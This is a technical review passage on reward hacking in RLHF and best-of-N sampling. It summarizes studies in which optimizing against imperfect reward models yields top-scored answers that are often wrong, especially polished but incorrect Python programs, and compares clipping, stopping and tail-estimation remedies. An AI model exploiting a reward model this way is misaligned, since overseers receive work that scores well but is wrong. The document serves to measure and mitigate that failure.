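In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting scores while training a 2-billion-parameter model. An LLM judge then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before this training. With unmodified scores, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons after adjustment for length. This rose to 70.8% when they subtracted the score of a reference response and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1.

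Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave a win rate of 0%, possibly because that range rises with the scores and so never sets a fixed ceiling. The sigmoid's success is also not clear evidence about tails, because Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to steadier training of the critic, a network that predicts future reward. They found a smaller benefit with a training method that has no critic.

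Limiting scores has a drawback when true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developers clipped its rewards, the agent would have no incentive to make very large gains larger or very large losses smaller. Suppose a trade earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 with probability 1%. It loses about 9 on average, but if rewards are clipped to between −10 and 10, its average reward is 0.89.

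Clipping gains also limits the true value the optimizer can reach. In the earlier example, where value and error were both Pareto with tail indices of 3.5 and 3, a cap of 100 would hold the average true value near 14 however weak the penalty, because an option worth 10,000 would score the same as one worth 100. A cap of 10,000 would raise that limit to about 140.

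## Tails and selection measured in language reward models

How good the top-scoring option is depends on the scoring model's errors. Measuring a real model's errors requires scores for many options and true values for at least those near the top of the ranking. The evidence here covers only language reward models. The errors of world models or engineering simulators may have quite different tails.

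### True reward that rises and then falls

Paying people to grade every answer is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then selected answers with the small models. True reward, meaning the large model's score, first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it closely followed

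true reward = d · (α − β·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline, and α and β are constants for each small model. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 options, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the level of a random pick, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 10 options, the formula returns to zero at about 740, and if the peak is at 1,000, it does so at about 50 billion. Beyond that point the formula predicts results worse than random, but for a good reward model this is a very long extrapolation.

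More training data and larger reward models both improved the results, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with various KL penalties. The penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, so its effect resembled stopping training earlier. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

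### Testing scores for heavy tails

A standard test for a power-law tail is the Hill estimator. We sort the scores from highest to lowest, x₁, x₂ and so on, choose a number k, and compute

H = average of ln(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁) over the k highest scores.

For a power law with tail index a, the logarithm of this ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so H settles near 1/a, or 0.33 when a is 3. For a light tail, H keeps shrinking as k covers a smaller share of the scores. With standard Gaussian scores, H is about 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.06 for the top 0.01%.

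The estimate depends on where zero is set, and reward model scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every Gaussian score doesn't change which option is chosen, but it lowers H for the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.03. A single value of H therefore means little, and one has to look at how H changes with k.

Kwa and colleagues applied this test to two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked Gaussian. Starling's were ambiguous because H was about 0.20 for the highest scores, which would mean a tail index of 5, but fluctuated elsewhere. On 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly Gaussian and H never stabilized. They give this second result more weight because a language model is a more realistic source of options than random tokens.

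A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about scores that occur once in a million draws, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences by changing tokens step by step. The best one they found scored only 2.24, and the Llama model was very unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, the same as best-of-N with 1.7 million options, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search found none of the enormous scores at low KL divergence that make a KL penalty fail, though a better search might find some.

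The log-survival plot avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. A quick version needs only the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles of the scores. The gaps between successive percentiles shrink from 0.76 to 0.63 for a standard Gaussian, stay at 2.3 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and grow from 5.4 to 11.5 for a Pareto distribution with tail index 3 and minimum 1.

Even this check can give the wrong label. For the log-normal error with a standard deviation of 0.24 on the log scale, the gaps are 0.35 and 0.34, which looks slightly lighter than exponential although the distribution is heavy-tailed. The wrong label would do little harm here, because the earlier calculation for this error showed that its heavy tail hardly matters in any realistic search.

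### Gaussian-looking scores and worse-than-random choices

True reward can fall even when scores are light-tailed if the error depends on true value, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues favour. In the earlier example, bad options had more variable Gaussian errors than good ones. A Hill plot of all the scores would indicate light tails, yet nearly all the highest scores would belong to bad options.

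Kwa and colleagues offered this as a conjecture, because they measured scores without true values. More recent data support it, partly through the same reward model. Gui and colleagues included Starling among 13 reward models that they tested on problems with checkable answers. On a set of Python exercises, the program that Starling scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. Independent error cannot cause that, whatever its tail. (Kwa and colleagues tested Starling's tail on general text, so its scores for programs could also be heavy-tailed.)

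### Failures concentrated in code

Gui and colleagues used a public collection of responses that four language models wrote for five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions across many subjects, instruction following, and MBPP+, the set of Python exercises. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 responses to each prompt.

The tail excess is how much more often the four highest-scored of the 32 responses are correct than all responses are. It was positive in 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. All six negative cases were on MBPP+.

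| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Tail excess, in percentage points | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

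Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise and fall. For four of the others, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and pick a program at random. All six models ordered pairs of programs about as well as a coin toss or worse, so their errors were not confined to the top scores. Reversing Starling's scores would have ordered 61% of pairs correctly. Large size did not prevent these failures, since the Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters.

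The wrong programs near the top tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code. Gui and colleagues describe these as correlations, which do not show that the reward models respond to polish itself.

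The result also depends on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B but −12.7 on those by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excesses of the other five reward models also changed sign depending on the language model, so a reward model that passes an audit with one language model may fail with another.

This collection has only 32 responses per prompt, too few to reveal rarer faults. The best of 32 falls in the top 0.1% of scores only about 3% of the time. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues did not attempt log-survival plots on these data.

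### The same answers in a different format

A second experiment by Gui and colleagues went further up the ranking. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. Four reward models then scored the answers. When given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline on either set.

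The researchers then removed the question and presented the answer as if a user had sent it. On MATH-500, the success rate of one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, now peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8) by N = 256. The answers were the same as before, so the change must come from the scores.

One possible explanation is that Tulu cannot score an answer properly without its question. Gui and colleagues tested this by keeping the normal conversation format but replacing each question with either the wrong question or a note that the question had been omitted.

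| What Tulu received | Pairs ordered correctly | Excess correctness in the top 1%, in percentage points | Peak N | Fall by N = 256, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, not significant |
| Answer alone, as a user's message | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Note in place of the question | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, not significant |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, not significant |

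The failure largely disappeared when the format was normal, even though the question was still missing, so the unusual format probably contributed. This pattern resembles an extremal effect in which every input is unfamiliar. Gui and colleagues estimate that in the failing format, correctness stopped rising with the score at around the 75th percentile, compared with about the 99th when Tulu also received the question. The top-scored answers in that format were shorter than the rest and less likely to present a clearly marked final answer, so a bias towards long answers does not explain the failure.

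Without the question, Tulu ordered only 57% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, slightly fewer than on MATH-500. The missing information did not significantly lower the success rate on GSM8K either.

### Predicting where a limit on N helps

Gui and colleagues turned the tail excess into a rule for choosing N. They split each task's prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they found the value of N from 1 to 32 that worked best there and applied it to the other half. Otherwise they kept N at 32. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests.

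A cap on N reliably helped in only nine of the 130 cases, eight of them on MBPP+. Gui and colleagues used the AUC to compare how well three measurements predict these cases. The AUC is the probability that a random case where a cap helps gets a higher risk rating than a random case where it doesn't, so it is 0.5 for a useless measurement.

- Tail excess: 0.983
- Accuracy in ordering pairs: 0.972
- Spread of the highest scores, without any true values: 0.355

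Ordinary accuracy did nearly as well as tail excess, a measure designed for the top of the ranking. This is expected when the failing models are poor everywhere. The small advantage of tail excess could be due to chance, both on the AUC and on average precision, which gives more weight to finding the rare positive cases. There were only nine positive cases, mostly from a handful of reward models, so the order of the two measures could easily reverse on new data.

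The caps raised the success rate by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with negative tail excess, and by 0.85 points across all 65. A softer method, which picks a response at random but gives higher-ranked ones a greater chance, raised it by almost exactly as much. Where the best N is 1, both methods in effect ignore the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the limit by the amount of training data instead. In their theoretical model, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of responses suits a given prompt and true values are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is then at most

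σ · √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

however large the search. They recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow like ln(pM), which for best-of-N means letting N grow roughly in proportion to M. Their own construction for reaching gains of this order compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, so it supports a search that grows only like √M.

Adding data helps little under this formula. If p is 1, increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000, the size of their largest dataset, raises the bound by about 10%. The model also omits an important ability of real reward models, which can score a new response by its similarity to old ones. The model is a better guide to how the limit should grow than to its value on a particular task.

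### Ten thousand answers to the same problem

Yano and colleagues studied much larger searches. They used a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the responses. Yano and colleagues then compared the scores of right and wrong answers in three sets: GSM8K and MATH answers by Llama 3 8B, and MATH answers by Pythia 12B, an older and weaker model.

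Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and set, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of them. The table shows five of the combinations. Its last column gives N\*, calculated from these figures with their crossover formula as if each group's scores followed a single Gaussian.

| Reward model and answers | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | Variance, right | Variance, wrong | Crossover N\* |
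|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, GSM8K by Llama | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.49 | 1.4 | about 20 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, GSM8K by Llama | 6.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 | about 120 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, MATH by Llama | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | about 25,000 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, MATH by Pythia | −0.78 | −5.2 | 19 | 20 | beyond any search |
| Skywork Qwen 4B, MATH by Llama | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | none |

The same reward model can therefore have a crossover at about a hundred options on one set of answers and effectively none on another.

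Yano and colleagues take the larger variance of wrong answers' scores as evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice, but their own data on the shape of the score distributions weaken this inference. In 12 of the 18 combinations, including all six on GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores extend further below their centre than above it. Very low scores increase the variance, but best-of-N never selects the answers that receive them. The Gaussian formula assumes the scores are symmetric, so it may overstate the risk of reward hacking.

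The Gaussian assumption also fits poorly in many cases. The scores of Pythia's wrong answers passed a test for a Gaussian distribution on only 5% of problems when scored by RAMO and 45% when scored by Skywork's Llama-based model. Skewed distributions fit better.

On 71% of problems, right answers had a higher average score and wrong answers had a larger variance, so the theory predicts that success will eventually decline on most problems. Average success still kept rising over the tested range. With Skywork Qwen 8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 options to 39.5% at 8,192. Either the predicted decline comes after 8,192 options for many problems, or the upper tails differ from what the variances suggest.

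### Stopping early without knowing the right answers

In practice, nobody knows which responses are correct, so N\* can't be calculated directly. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping Gaussians to the scores seen so far and assume that the one with the higher mean consists of correct responses. The rule stops the search once it has drawn at least 32 responses, the Gaussian with the lower mean has the larger variance, and the estimated N\* is no greater than the number already drawn.

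At a planned budget of 8,192 responses, the stopping rule reduced compute by 21% to 28% for three Skywork models and changed overall success by less than 0.1 percentage points. For a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, it reduced compute by 32% and raised success by 0.7 points. The rule can also stop too soon, which lowered success by about 0.4 points for Skywork Qwen 8B at a planned budget of 1,024.

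Early stopping was less effective at preventing a decline. On the problems where success fell as the search grew, success with Skywork Qwen 8B dropped from 15.7% at 32 options to 4.9% at 8,192, and early stopping raised that 4.9% to 8.6%. Across the four reward models, the rule recovered between 29% and 44% of what the longer search had lost, so stopping at 32 would have worked much better on these problems. But one can identify these problems only afterwards, and stopping every search at 32 would have given up the gains on the others.

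Right answers had the higher average score on 89% of problems, so the assumption about which group is right was usually sound. The harmful mistake is stopping a search that would have recovered later. This requires wrong answers to have both the higher mean and the smaller variance, which happened on 1.4% of problems. Yano and colleagues note that requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means would reduce this to 0.4%, while still covering most of the problems where stopping should help.

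### Whether the shape of the scores is enough

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also use only the scores, but they adjust how strongly to favour high scores instead of when to stop. They rescale the scores so that the maximum possible score is 1 and assume that the share of responses within a distance g of the maximum is about g^(1/κ). Under this assumption, about 32% of responses score above 0.9 when κ is 2, and about 1% do when κ is 0.5. They estimate κ for each prompt by applying a Hill estimator to the distances from the maximum.

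They call a large κ a heavy tail, which differs from the usual meaning. A score with a maximum is always light-tailed in the usual sense, and κ measures how crowded the top of the range is.

Their method picks a response at random, giving a response with score r a weight of

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

The constant λ sets the overall strength of selection, and κ₀ is a typical value of κ. If κ is small, α is near 1 and the weight grows exponentially with the score. If κ is large, α is near 2 and the weight grows only linearly. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 in the exponential case, and 1.8 times as likely in the linear case.

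The argument for this rule compares upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible one. A method with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily perform better, so the experiments matter more. Hsu and colleagues tested searches of up to 1,024 responses on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models and four reward models. As the number of responses grew, best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while a fixed cautious method levelled off early. Their adaptive method succeeded more often than the cautious one and avoided the decline. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where another reward model supplied the true values.

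Both October papers dispute the idea behind it. Yano and colleagues argue that a heavy tail in the overall scores is harmless if it comes from right answers. Gui and colleagues argue that the shape of the score distribution cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are mostly right or mostly wrong, citing the AUC of 0.355 for score spread.

They are correct in principle. In the earlier example, half of all answers are right, and scores are Gaussian, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for right answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. The best-scoring of 25 answers is right 87% of the time. If the right and wrong labels are swapped, the scores have exactly the same distribution, but the best-scoring answer is right only 13% of the time. A method that uses only scores therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

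The argument also applies to Yano and colleagues' own stopping rule, since it uses only scores. The rule works as well as it does because it also assumes that the group with the higher mean is right, and they checked how often that holds. Best-of-Tails instead assumes that caution is needed when many scores fall near the top of the range. Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that this was often true for their models and tasks.

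The AUC of 0.355 is weaker evidence against Best-of-Tails than it looks, because its interval of 0.13 to 0.59 includes 0.5, the value expected by chance, and because it was computed for a simple measure of spread, not κ. Gui and colleagues could not test the method itself because their reward models' scores had no known maximum to measure distances from. The need for a maximum also limits Best-of-Tails in practice, since setting it well above any score that occurs makes κ appear small and the method select aggressively.

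Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 responses and can fail when the scores form several clusters. One would expect clusters when a reward model separates right answers from wrong ones, and Yano and colleagues' rule depends on finding them. The two methods therefore suit different score distributions, and neither provides a way to check its assumption from the scores alone.

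Checking the assumption requires knowing the true values of responses. For mathematics and code, researchers can get these values for a sample of responses by comparing final answers or running tests, and then measure the tail excess directly. Open-ended advice often can't be checked this way, which makes methods that need only scores most attractive there, but also makes it hardest to find out whether they work.
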